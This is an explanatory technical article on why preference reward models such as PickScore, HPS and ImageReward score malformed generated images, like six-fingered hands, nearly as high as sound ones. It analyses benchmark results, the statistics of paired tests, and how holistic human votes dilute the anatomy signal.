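# Why reward models miss anatomical and structural errors in generated images

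## What preference reward models do and what counts as a structural error

Text-to-image generators are AI models that turn a written prompt into a picture. Their developers rely on a second kind of model, the preference reward model, which learns from human choices between images and then gives any new image a single score. For example, a generator might make two pictures from a prompt for a portrait of a woman waving in evening light. Both are sharp, well lit and flattering, but in one the raised hand has six fingers. A preference reward model may well give both pictures the same score.

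Many commonly used scorers rate a malformed image as highly as a well-formed one. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that several of them were close to chance at preferring the well-formed image. Developers use these scores to train, filter and compare generators, so an error that the score misses can pass through all three stages.

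A reward model takes only the finished image and usually the prompt as input, so the same model can score images from diffusion, flow-matching and autoregressive generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move at each moment, and follows it from noise to image. An autoregressive model builds the image as a sequence of small coded pieces, predicting each piece from the ones before it, as a language model predicts words.

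### From votes to a score

Preference reward models are trained on large numbers of human choices between images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these choices through a web application. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. The experiments used 583,747 of these training examples. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons (36 for nine images without ties), and 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 of them.

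Each training example for the reward model consists of a prompt, two images and a winner. The winner reflects an overall judgment, and the data doesn't record whether the hand, the light or the colours decided it. Xu and colleagues did ask their annotators to rate prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness separately, but the training loss for their reward model uses only the ranking.

To get from votes to scores, nearly all of these projects use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The reward model assigns image A a number r(A) and image B a number r(B), both for the same prompt, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference:

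P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each vote is −log P(winner preferred to loser), and training lowers its average over the whole collection. For ties, Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to one half for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

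Suppose the reward model scores portrait A at 1.2 and portrait B at 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. If the voter chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the voter chose B, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31. In both cases training raises the chosen portrait's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the voter didn't make (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second).

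Over many votes, this procedure turns vote shares into score differences. For portrait pairs that differ only by a sixth finger, the best-fitting score difference is about 1 if voters pick the five-fingered hand 73% of the time, and about 0.4 if they pick it 60% of the time. If voters split evenly because they did not notice the finger or did not care, the difference is zero, and a reward model that fits those votes perfectly will score the two portraits the same. Few pairs in real collections differ in only one way. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that the two images in a vote often differ in style, artifacts and meaning at once.

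Adding the same number to every score in the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Training therefore sets no score below which an image counts as malformed. A reward of 1.2 means only that the model predicts that the image is more likely to be preferred than one with a reward of 0.2 for the same prompt.

### The families of scorers

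The older preference reward models start from CLIP or BLIP, two networks trained to match images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and the closer the two vectors lie, the better the match. PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, keeps this design and adjusts the encoders until the dot product of the two vectors predicts human votes. The Human Preference Score (HPS) series began the same way. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 choices and kept another 153,000 for testing. ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, uses BLIP to combine the image and text features, then passes them through a small network that outputs the score.

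Aesthetic and image-quality scorers judge the image without the prompt. The best known is the LAION aesthetic predictor. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes its second version as five small layers fitted by regression on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. It was trained on absolute ratings of single images, not choices between two. Researchers also use MANIQA and DeQA, which score general image quality, as rewards or as checks on training.

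Object-detector rewards have a narrower scope and measure whether the objects named in the prompt appear in the image. A detector such as Grounding DINO locates objects from a text description, and the reward rises when it finds them. If the prompt is for a bird above a pair of scissors, the detector has to find both objects.

The newest family of reward models builds on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also accept images and can answer questions about them. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) puts a small scoring network on top of a VLM and trains it on 1.17 million comparisons. The resulting model predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, which is meant to reduce the effect of doubtful votes. LLaVA-Reward (*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2025) also trains a VLM with the Bradley-Terry loss, while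 UnifiedReward is a VLM fine-tuned to output image scores directly. Su and colleagues asked a VLM without extra training whether a picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

Strictly speaking, only scorers that learn from human choices are preference reward models. This section also covers aesthetic predictors and detectors because developers use them as rewards too, often several at a time. Preference models are now trained on much more data than before. Arena is a company whose public leaderboard ranks generators by blind user votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that Arena trained on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators.

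### What counts as a structural error

A structural error is a visible fault in the form of a body or object, such as an extra finger, a fused limb or a warped racket. An anatomical error is a structural error in a human or animal body. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines categories of conspicuous image defects for a benchmark's annotators, and four of the categories cover structural errors.

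| Kind of error | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | Too many or too few of a small repeated part | Six fingers, missing teeth, a third wheel on a bicycle |
| Merged or disconnected parts | Parts join, separate or pass through each other in an impossible way | Two hands that run together, a leg attached in the wrong place |
| Locally warped part | One part is malformed, though its number and attachment are not the main fault | A hand that has collapsed into a lump, a bent racket frame |
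| Implausible body layout | The large-scale plan of the body is wrong | A third arm, a missing leg, a second head |

The boundaries between the rows are partly conventional. Zhang and colleagues put a sixth finger under counts and a third arm under body layout, because the arm is a major part; both are anatomical errors. Two fused fingers could look like a missing finger, and annotators were told to classify by the main defect. The benchmark has a fifth category for scenes that break physics or contain garbled writing. A wrong reflection in a mirror is a fault in the picture but not a structural error, because the mirror and the person in front of it may both be well formed.

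A structural error is also different from a mismatch with the prompt. If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows three healthy ones, the count is wrong but no cat is malformed. The waving woman with six fingers matches her prompt but has a structural error. Xu and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023 when they listed common failings of image generators. They listed "Body Problem", their name for distorted, incomplete or duplicated body parts, separately from text-image alignment. A reward model that checks only whether the requested things are present will not penalize malformed versions of them.

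Deliberate strangeness is harder to distinguish from structural errors. A prompt may call for a six-armed goddess or a melting clock, and then the odd form is correct. If someone asks for a six-fingered hand and gets five fingers, the picture has a prompt mismatch but no structural error. Hong and colleagues faced this problem with their defect detector, a model built specifically to find structural errors. They instruct the underlying VLM to disregard deliberate artistic styles and intentional surreal elements. Real bodies vary too, so Zhang and colleagues tell the models they test that a person can naturally have four or fewer fingers on a hand. The same shape can therefore be an error in one picture and not in another, and a scorer that doesn't take the prompt as input cannot always distinguish the two cases.

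### How developers use the scores, and what can go wrong

When Kirstain and colleagues released PickScore they already had four uses in mind: comparing generators, choosing among samples, building better datasets and training.

Researchers compare generators by running each one on a fixed list of prompts and averaging the scores. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark this way, with separate prompt lists for animation, concept art, painting and photographs. Developers choose among samples by generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Xu and colleagues show the top picks out of 64. Developers also use scores to filter training data. Wu and colleagues report that the data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, was cleaned partly with an aesthetic predictor. Ma and colleagues kept only the top tenth of the photographs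 in each subject category by aesthetic score when they assembled the real images for HPSv3.

Training puts the most pressure on the score. The developer changes the generator itself so that its images earn more reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original:

maximise: average r(image, prompt) − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images has moved from the original one, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Some methods pass the reward's gradient directly back into the generator. Others use reinforcement learning, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several images for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

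In all four uses, the score stands in for the picture's true quality, which nobody can measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a stand-in a proxy reward and defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy. A proxy combines many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. The two portraits, for example, have the same proxy reward, though most people who look at the hands would say one portrait is better.

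Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to represent falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A blind spot in the scorer is not enough to cause reward hacking. Suppose one in five portraits from a generator has a malformed hand, and the score does not depend on hands, even indirectly. The highest-scoring of 64 samples will then have a malformed hand one time in five, the same as a single random sample, and drawing more samples doesn't change that rate. But if malformed pictures also tend to have other features that raise the score, such as richer colour or a more dramatic pose, selection and training will favour those pictures, and the average reward will rise while the hands get worse.

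## Testing reward models on pairs of sound and malformed images

A single score can't show whether a reward model detected a sixth finger, because preference scores have no natural zero. Researchers therefore use paired tests, in which the model scores a sound and a malformed image for the same prompt, and they check which one scores higher.

Hong and colleagues give a scorer 1 for a correct ranking, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a wrong ranking, and average over all pairs:

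accuracy = (correct + 0.5 × tied) / number of pairs

A scorer that guesses, or that gives every picture the same score, will get an accuracy of about 0.5. An accuracy below 0.5 means that the malformed picture gets the higher score more often than the sound one. Different kinds of failure can produce the same accuracy. On ten pairs, six correct and four wrong rankings give 0.6, and so do two correct rankings and eight ties.

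### Eight scorers on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs. HPS is Human Preference Score v2, and Aesthetic Score is the LAION predictor. ORM is a VLM that other researchers fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The last column below is calculated from the counts, excluding ties.

| Scorer | What the score is meant to measure | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Correct among untied pairs |
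|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and prompt match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of the named objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ORM | Prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51% |
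| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 40% |

MANIQA scored 80 out of 202, or 0.396, which Hong and colleagues report as 0.39. Their defect detector, ArtifactReward, reached 0.80 on the same pairs.

Random guessing would pick the sound image in 101 of the 202 pairs on average. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 202), or about 0.035, so about 95% of the time guessing would score between 0.43 and 0.57, or 87 to 115 correct pairs. HPS, with 108 correct, and DeQA, with 104, both fall inside that range, so this test doesn't show that either model does better than guessing.

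This does not show that the reward models are guessing. The 95% interval around the HPS result runs from about 0.47 to 0.60, so HPS may still be modestly sensitive to malformed parts. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 780 pairs to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a scorer with a true accuracy of 0.55 from random guessing.

Aesthetic Score (84) and MANIQA (80) fall below the range. Coin flips would give a result at least as far from 101 as Aesthetic Score's about 2% of the time, and as far as MANIQA's about 0.4% of the time. With eight scorers in the table, one result at the 2% level is not very surprising. If we divide the usual 5% threshold by eight to allow for this, only MANIQA's result of the two remains statistically significant.

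The standard error of 0.035 applies only to scorers that never tie. Each tie counts as 0.5, which pulls the accuracy towards 0.5 and shrinks its standard error. For scorers with many ties, it is easier to drop the tied pairs and calculate how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. A coin would match Grounding DINO's split of 46 to 13 less than once in 10,000 tries, and ORM's 39 to 14 about once in a thousand. Grounding DINO's accuracy of 0.58 is therefore much stronger evidence of some sensitivity to structure than HPS's 0.53, even though the two numbers are close.

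Grounding DINO and ORM fail mostly by giving both pictures the same score, because both contain the requested objects. When the scores differ, the sound picture scores higher about three times out of four. HPS, DeQA, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA never tie, so all their failures are wrong rankings. A developer who used Grounding DINO to keep the higher-scoring picture in each pair would keep the malformed one in 13 of the 202 pairs and have to settle 143 ties by chance or with another reward. With Aesthetic Score, the developer would keep the malformed one in 118 pairs.

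The scorers detect malformed objects some of the time, and their accuracy varies a great deal. ImageReward ranks the sound picture higher about twice as often as the malformed one. UnifiedReward does so more than three times as often, although it ties on nearly half the pairs. ImageReward's lead over HPS is about three standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Both models are trained on human choices, so such training does not by itself reduce a model to chance on this test. None of the eight scorers is close to accurate enough for a developer to rely on it to catch malformed objects.

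### What else differs within a pair

Hong and colleagues say they curated a small diagnostic set of pairs, each with one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt, labeled by human judgment. Neither the paper nor its supplement names the generator or explains how the prompts and images were chosen. The team used the generator Janus-Pro in its training experiments but doesn't say whether it produced the pairs. If most of the images came from one or two generators, the accuracies measure how scorers handle those generators' characteristic faults. If several pairs share a prompt, they are not independent evidence, so the true standard error is larger than 0.035.

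It is also unclear what the full set of images shows. The four example prompts in the paper describe shoes and a chair, a table and a hat, a bird above a pair of scissors, and a handbag to the left of a toaster, with no people. The full set may well include people, but ImageReward's score of 0.68 is not a safe estimate of its accuracy on hands.

In these four examples, HPS is higher for the malformed picture every time, Grounding DINO ties every time, and ORM ties three times. The HPS gap is only 0.0015 for the table and hat (0.2878 against 0.2893), but about 40 times as large for the handbag and toaster (0.2272 against 0.2896). In that second pair, ORM, which measures prompt match, gives the sound picture 0.60 and the malformed one 1.00. The sound picture probably matches its prompt less well, which may be why its HPS score is lower. A scorer that takes prompt match into account could then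 be right to rank the malformed picture higher.

This can happen because the two images are generated separately and share little besides the prompt. They can differ in aesthetics, lack of artifacts, anatomical accuracy, composition, object adherence and style, the six attributes that Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson consider in their study of what people and multimodal language models attend to when judging pairs of synthetic images.

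A simple model makes the effect clearer. Let the score of the sound picture minus that of the malformed one be

d = δ + ε

where δ is the penalty that the scorer gives for the defect, and ε covers everything else that differs between the pictures. If ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ(δ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 0.53 corresponds to a penalty of a little under a tenth of σ, and 0.68 to a bit less than half of σ. A near-chance result can therefore come from a scorer with no penalty for the defect, or from one with a small penalty that differences in colour, pose and composition swamp. The 202 pairs cannot separate these two cases.

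In this model, a scorer can also fall below 0.5 without rewarding malformation itself. If the malformed pictures tend to be sharper or more vivid, the mean of ε is negative and can outweigh a small penalty for malformation. This seems a more likely explanation for MANIQA's 0.39 than that it scores objects higher for being bent, though testing it would require measuring sharpness and colour on the same pairs.

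The confound matters less for practical purposes, because a developer who picks the best of 64 samples, or trains a generator with GRPO, is also comparing separate generations that differ in many ways. Accuracy on such pairs is close to what that developer needs to measure, provided the pairs resemble the generator's own output. But it doesn't explain why the scorer fails. To find that out, researchers need cleaner labels and, better still, images that differ only in the defect.

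### BodyMetric and its ratings of body realism

In *BodyMetric*, Andreou, Vivek and colleagues at Amazon (2024) built a dataset of rated images of bodies, tested existing scorers on it, and trained their own scorer.

The BodyRealism dataset contains 30,622 generated images from about 2,000 prompts that cover more than 200 actions. Most of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion. Andreou and colleagues aimed for one person per image, discarded the exceptions, and blurred all faces for privacy. Five trained annotators rated each body from 1 to 10 without seeing the prompt. Scores of 1 to 3 meant major faults, such as an extra or missing arm or leg; 4 to 7 meant lesser faults, such as extra or missing fingers; and 8 to 10 meant no obvious fault. The team removed outlying ratings and combined the rest into one score per image. They also added 1,705 photographs of real people and gave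 each a fixed score of 9.

Unlike in a holistic vote, the annotators were instructed to judge only the body, and they rated one image at a time. Under these instructions, a pretty background should not raise a malformed figure's rating. Andreou and colleagues chose ratings over forced choices partly because both images in a pair may have faults, in which case a forced choice would produce a misleading label.

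Each test pair matches images for the same prompt, using only images rated below 3 or above 7. A portrait whose only fault is a sixth finger would normally be rated between 4 and 7, so it would not appear in any pair. The test therefore covers gross faults, mostly in arms, legs and posture, which should be easy to detect.

Ties work differently here than in the test by Hong and colleagues. Two bodies rated above 7 count as a true tie, as do two rated below 3, and the team balanced the pairs so that about half are ties. A scorer has three possible answers for each pair: the first image, the second, or a tie. It gives a tie when its predicted probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which the team set separately for each scorer on validation data. On the test set of about 1,000 pairs, the share of right answers was:

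| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between CLIP's image and text vectors) | 0.50 |
| PickScore | 0.50 |
| PickScore fine-tuned on BodyRealism | 0.58 |
| BodyMetric | 0.61 |

The test allows three possible answers, and about half the pairs are true ties, so a scorer that always answered "tie" would have an accuracy of about 0.50. Choosing one image from each pair by coin toss would be right only about a quarter of the time, since it would miss all the ties and half of the other pairs. Because the team tuned each threshold for accuracy, a scorer with no information about bodies would end up answering "tie" almost every time. CLIPScore and PickScore did no better than always answering "tie", even on missing limbs. These accuracies are not directly comparable with those on the 202 pairs.

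Fine-tuning PickScore on the body labels raised its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58, a gain of more than three standard errors on 1,000 pairs. The network design stayed the same and fine-tuning started from PickScore's weights, so part of PickScore's failure must come from what its original training rewarded.

BodyMetric adds a 3D body prior, which is information about how human bodies are normally built. The prior comes from SMPL-X, a parametric model of the body, hands and face that its developers fitted to thousands of 3D scans. Another program, PIXIE, estimates the SMPL-X body that best fits the picture. Since SMPL-X can only represent a body with the ordinary set of parts, the estimate has two arms even when the picture shows three.

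BodyMetric then works in four steps:

1. CLIP encoders, with PickScore's weights as the starting point, turn the image and the prompt into vectors.
2. A small network turns the 3D keypoints of the estimated body into a third vector.
3. Another small network merges the image and body vectors.
4. The score is the inner product of the merged vector and the prompt vector.

The merged vector is meant to reflect any mismatch between the body in the picture and the normal body that PIXIE fitted to it. Training uses about 160,000 pairs and a loss function similar to PickScore's.

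The evidence that the prior helps is weaker than the evidence that the labels help. BodyMetric's accuracy of 0.61 is 0.03 above the fine-tuned PickScore's, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Andreou and colleagues also tried supplying the body information in two other ways. Drawing the estimated body over the picture gave 0.59, and pulling the image vector towards the body vector during training gave 0.57, slightly below the result with no prior. Since all these models were tested on the same pairs, comparing their results pair by pair could give a better test of the prior than comparing overall accuracies. The training loss made a larger difference, as a version that predicted the 1-to-10 rating directly reached only 0.46.

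Even the best of these models is wrong on about four pairs in ten. Some of those errors are less serious than they sound, because a model is also marked wrong for calling two good bodies different. Andreou and colleagues report that BodyMetric performs poorly when a body part merges with clothing or an animal. It handles only one person at a time, and they warn that it may need further fine-tuning for very different generators. The generators in the dataset are now old, so its score of 0.61 is a poor guide to BodyMetric's performance on images from current ones.

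The two images in each test pair are still generated separately, so they also differ in background and style. The ratings make the labels cleaner than those for the 202 pairs, but they don't remove this confound.

### Correcting only the limbs

For a much smaller test, Andreou and colleagues did hold the rest of the picture fixed. They asked experts to edit generated images and repair missing, extra or deformed arms, legs, hands, feet, fingers and toes. The experts were to leave faces, background, colours and resolution alone. Each scorer then scored the original and the corrected version, and a softmax turned the two scores into probabilities that sum to one. A scorer that penalises structural errors should give the corrected version more than 0.50. The paper shows three examples, with these probabilities for the corrected version:

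| Scorer | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ImageReward | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| PickScore | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| BodyMetric | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

ImageReward gives the corrected body the higher probability in one example and the malformed body the higher probability in two. PickScore scores the two bodies equally in the first example, the corrected body higher in the second, and the malformed body higher in the third. Both versions have the same composition, so differences in composition can't explain these results. In the simple model above, σ is now close to zero, and the remaining difference in score is mostly the scorer's response to the limbs, plus its response to any traces the editing left.

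This evidence is weak because there are only three examples, and the team picked them. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so BodyMetric's perfect score proves little by itself. The near-even probabilities from the other scorers are more informative because they show how little repairing a visibly wrong limb changed those scores.

The row of 0.50s for HPS may not mean that the paired scores were equal. A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, and HPS scores often differ by very little. In three of the four example pairs in the paper by Hong and colleagues, the difference is below 0.02, so a softmax applied directly to those scores would also give 0.50 after rounding. CLIP-based models often multiply such scores by a large number first, but Andreou and colleagues describe their inputs only as logits, which may or may not include this multiplier.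 Without it, a 0.50 could hide a small but consistent preference for the corrected body, which a paired test would have detected because it uses only the order of the scores.

The supplement to *BodyMetric* shows ImageReward's results on six more pairs, each made up of two separately generated images. ImageReward gave the less realistic body the higher probability in all six, from 0.54 to 0.80, while BodyMetric chose the more realistic one each time. These pairs are illustrations, so they don't yield an error rate, but they give some reason to doubt that ImageReward's good results on the 202 pairs would carry over to human bodies.

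### Inpainted distortions in MJ-Bench

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracies above 80% for several of the same scorers on a set of images with artifacts, which at first seems to contradict the findings above.

Each distortion pair begins with a good picture, either a generated image or a photograph of a person. Grounding DINO locates hands, faces, limbs and torsos. The procedure masks one of these regions at random, and an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, replaces it with a distorted version. Objects go through a similar process. People checked the results and kept 421 pairs: 169 with distorted faces, 152 with distorted limbs and 100 with distorted objects. Because the rest of each picture stays the same, these are localised pairs, meaning nearly identical images with the fault in a known region.

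The headline artifact figure also covers 700 pairs in which the worse image is a blurred copy of the better one, and blur is not a structural error. Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with tied pairs left out. Together, these two figures can be used to calculate each scorer's approximate accuracy if ties counted as half correct.

| Scorer | Ties counted as wrong | Ties left out | Ties counted as half (approximate) |
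|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 83.8% | 89.6% | 87% |
| Aesthetic Score | 69.6% | 92.5% | 82% |
| HPS v2.1 | 67.3% | 93.5% | 81% |
| ImageReward | 63.5% | 81.8% | 75% |

The order is almost the reverse of that on the 202 pairs, where ImageReward came first and Aesthetic Score second to last. Blur could account for much of this. If every pair has equal weight, a scorer that ranks all 700 blurred pairs correctly and guesses on the 421 distorted ones would have an accuracy of (700 + 210.5) / 1,121, or 81%. HPS v2.1 and Aesthetic Score have almost exactly that accuracy. Their results are therefore consistent with no sensitivity to distorted limbs, though they don't prove it. PickScore's 87% is too high for this explanation, because even if it ranked every blurred pair correctly, it would need about 65% accuracy on the distorted pairs under the same weighting.

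Inpainting may also give the filled region a different texture or sharpness from its surroundings, and some of the good pictures are real photographs. A scorer could therefore pick the original because it looks cleaner, even if it is insensitive to the shape of the hand. The 202 pairs don't have this problem because a generator produced both pictures whole. This difference may be another reason why scorers did better in MJ-Bench.

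MJ-Bench counts a scorer as correct only if it scores the better image higher by more than a set margin. When Chen and colleagues raised that margin, HPS v2.1's accuracy dropped quickly, while PickScore's dropped less. So HPS v2.1 had often ranked the images correctly by only a small difference in score, and a little noise could reverse the ranking.

Image order can affect the accuracy of VLMs that see both images at once. InternVL-Chat, an open model of the time, chose correctly on 91.8% of the artifact pairs when the better image came first and on 40.7% when it came second. A test that always put the better image first would have greatly overstated this model's accuracy. Among the proprietary VLMs of 2024, GPT-4o chose correctly on 98.7% of the artifact pairs, excluding ties, while Claude 3 Opus tied on most pairs.

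### Newer scorers

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a paired test that also runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results. The test covers PickScore, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, the HPS family and large VLMs such as GPT-5 on 365 pairs, each with one image generated from the correct prompt and one from an altered prompt. Because the test concerns spatial relations, the worse image is the one whose objects are not arranged as the correct prompt describes. A model could detect this mismatch very well and still miss a fused arm.

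HPSv3 is the obvious candidate for a new structural test because it builds on a VLM and has far more training data than its predecessors. Ma and colleagues tested it against general preference votes and report accuracies of 72.8% on PickScore's test set, 85.4% on HPS v2's, and 76.9% on their own. On their own set, HPSv3's accuracy is 19.3% higher than HPS v2's and 17.2% higher than PickScore's in relative terms, which puts the older models at about 64% and 66%.

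If HPS v2 predicts only about 64% of ordinary votes on a recent and varied set of images, then its 0.53 on malformed objects in the 202-pair test may partly reflect a general difficulty with such images, and only partly a specific failure on structure. HPSv3 might do better on malformed images for the same reason.

A reward model that predicts general votes well may still fail to prefer sound images to malformed ones. Suppose that one vote in ten depended on a malformed part. A scorer that guessed at random on those votes and got 80% of the others right would reach 77% overall, almost exactly HPSv3's accuracy on its own test set.

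## What human preference votes teach about anatomy

In a holistic vote, a person chooses between two whole images. If a portrait with a sixth finger loses, the recorded label doesn't show whether the finger was the reason. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* that pairs of separately generated images work well for teaching general preferences such as aesthetics, but are a weak way to teach anatomy because anatomical quality doesn't determine the label.

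### How overall accuracy hides the problem

Suppose again that in 100 of 1,000 votes, only one of the two images has a malformed hand, and that voters choose the other image in 65 of those 100. A reward model that always prefers the well-formed hand gets 65 of these votes right. A model that ignores hands, and has no other clue to these votes, gets about 50 right. If both models also get 630 of the other 900 votes right, their overall accuracies are 69.5% and 68.0%, so ignoring hands completely lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. In practice the difference would usually be even smaller, because other differences between the images would help the second model guess.

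A gap of this size is easy to miss because the Pick-a-Pic test set has 500 examples, which gives an accuracy near 70% a standard error of about 2 points.

Low accuracy can also look acceptable because people often disagree with each other. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward matched the human rankings on 65.1% of its test pairs. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts. These experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind.

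The training signal is diluted in the same way. On the 100 votes about hands, a model that gives even odds has an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicts a 65% chance of voters preferring the sound hand has the lowest possible average loss, 0.647. Averaged over all 1,000 votes, learning about hands lowers the loss by less than 0.005. A feature that influenced every vote as strongly would lower it by ten times as much.

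If both images have malformed hands, the vote gives no information about whether a well-formed hand is better, but training raises the winning image's score anyway.

### Where the votes come from

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image and changes the look of the whole picture. Users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images made at 3, so differences in overall look may have decided many votes. The app kept the winning image on screen and replaced only the loser, so a striking portrait with a sixth finger could win several votes in a row.

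Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), the data behind HPS v2, contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. Wu and colleagues paired images from different generators, so the images in a pair can differ in overall style as well as in their details. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the data can't show whether a choice was close or obvious.

For HPD v3, Ma and colleagues kept the HPD v2 prompts and added images from newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Infinity, Hunyuan, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. They also added 57,759 real photographs and the choices that Midjourney users made on Discord. The photographs should increase the number of anatomically correct bodies in the data. But photographs also differ from generated images in texture, grain and lighting, so a reward model could learn to prefer them without learning to detect malformed hands.

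ImageReward's annotators had much more detailed instructions. Before ranking the images for a prompt, they rated each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, prompt match and fidelity, and ticked boxes for specific problems, including "body problems". The guidelines also list a Spider-Man with more than two legs and a unicorn with several horns as failures of fidelity. But a car with its tyres visibly separated from its body could still get a 4 if the picture looked coordinated as a whole.

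Under the guidelines, annotators should also give fidelity more weight than prompt match in most cases. A clearly better match could outweigh a slight lack of fidelity, except in "sensitive areas", such as errors in a person's body. The annotation system rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's own ratings.

ImageReward's rankings should therefore reflect anatomy more than ordinary votes do. This may be one reason ImageReward did best of the eight existing scorers on the 202 pairs in the previous section, though it also differs from the others in its network and training images. The model learned only from the rankings, not from the body-problem ticks.

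The images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion outputs. On average, annotators flagged body problems in 21.14% of images, most often for prompts about people and art. The next most common problem, repeated generation, averaged 3.16%.

These figures are for single images, but they allow a rough estimate for pairs. If 21% of images had body problems and the flags were independent, 33% of pairs would have exactly one flagged image and about 4% would have two. But the flags must cluster by prompt, because some prompts, such as those for landscapes, don't call for people. If all the flagged images came from half of the prompts, exactly one image would be flagged in 24% of all pairs, and both in 9%. Within that half, both images would be flagged in about 18% of pairs.

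Under this second assumption, about 33,000 of ImageReward's 136,892 pairs would compare a flagged image with an unflagged one. This share is larger than in the worked example, so ImageReward's data probably had enough relevant pairs. They were hard to learn from because the images in each pair also differed in so many other ways.

### How much anatomy counts in VisionReward

The votes don't record reasons, but researchers can estimate how much each feature mattered. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, did this with a checklist of about 60 yes/no questions about an image. Several of them had also worked on ImageReward. They fitted the checklist score in four steps:

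1. Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images, with equal numbers from ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2.
2. The team fine-tuned CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to give the same answers.
3. The model answered the questions for both images in 44,000 pairs with known human preferences, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's data.
4. A logistic regression found the weights that best predicted the preferences from the differences between the two sets of answers.

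If xᵢ is 1 when the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", and wᵢ is the question's weight, then

R = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The regression is again a Bradley-Terry model, but a reader can see how much each question contributes to the score. The team worded the questions so that "yes" is always the better answer, and set any negative weight to zero when fitting the model. Negative weights arose because the answers to different questions are correlated, so a weight of zero can mean that other questions already cover the same fault, rather than that voters didn't care about it.

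The table shows how often the model's answers matched the annotators', how strongly each answer correlated with human preference (from −1 to 1), and the fitted weight.

| Question | Accuracy | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body completely correct? | 61.3% | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| Body free of errors? | 59.0% | 0.129 | 0 |
| Body free of obvious errors? | 82.6% | 0.135 | 0.055 |
| Body free of serious errors? | 90.8% | 0.121 | 0.030 |
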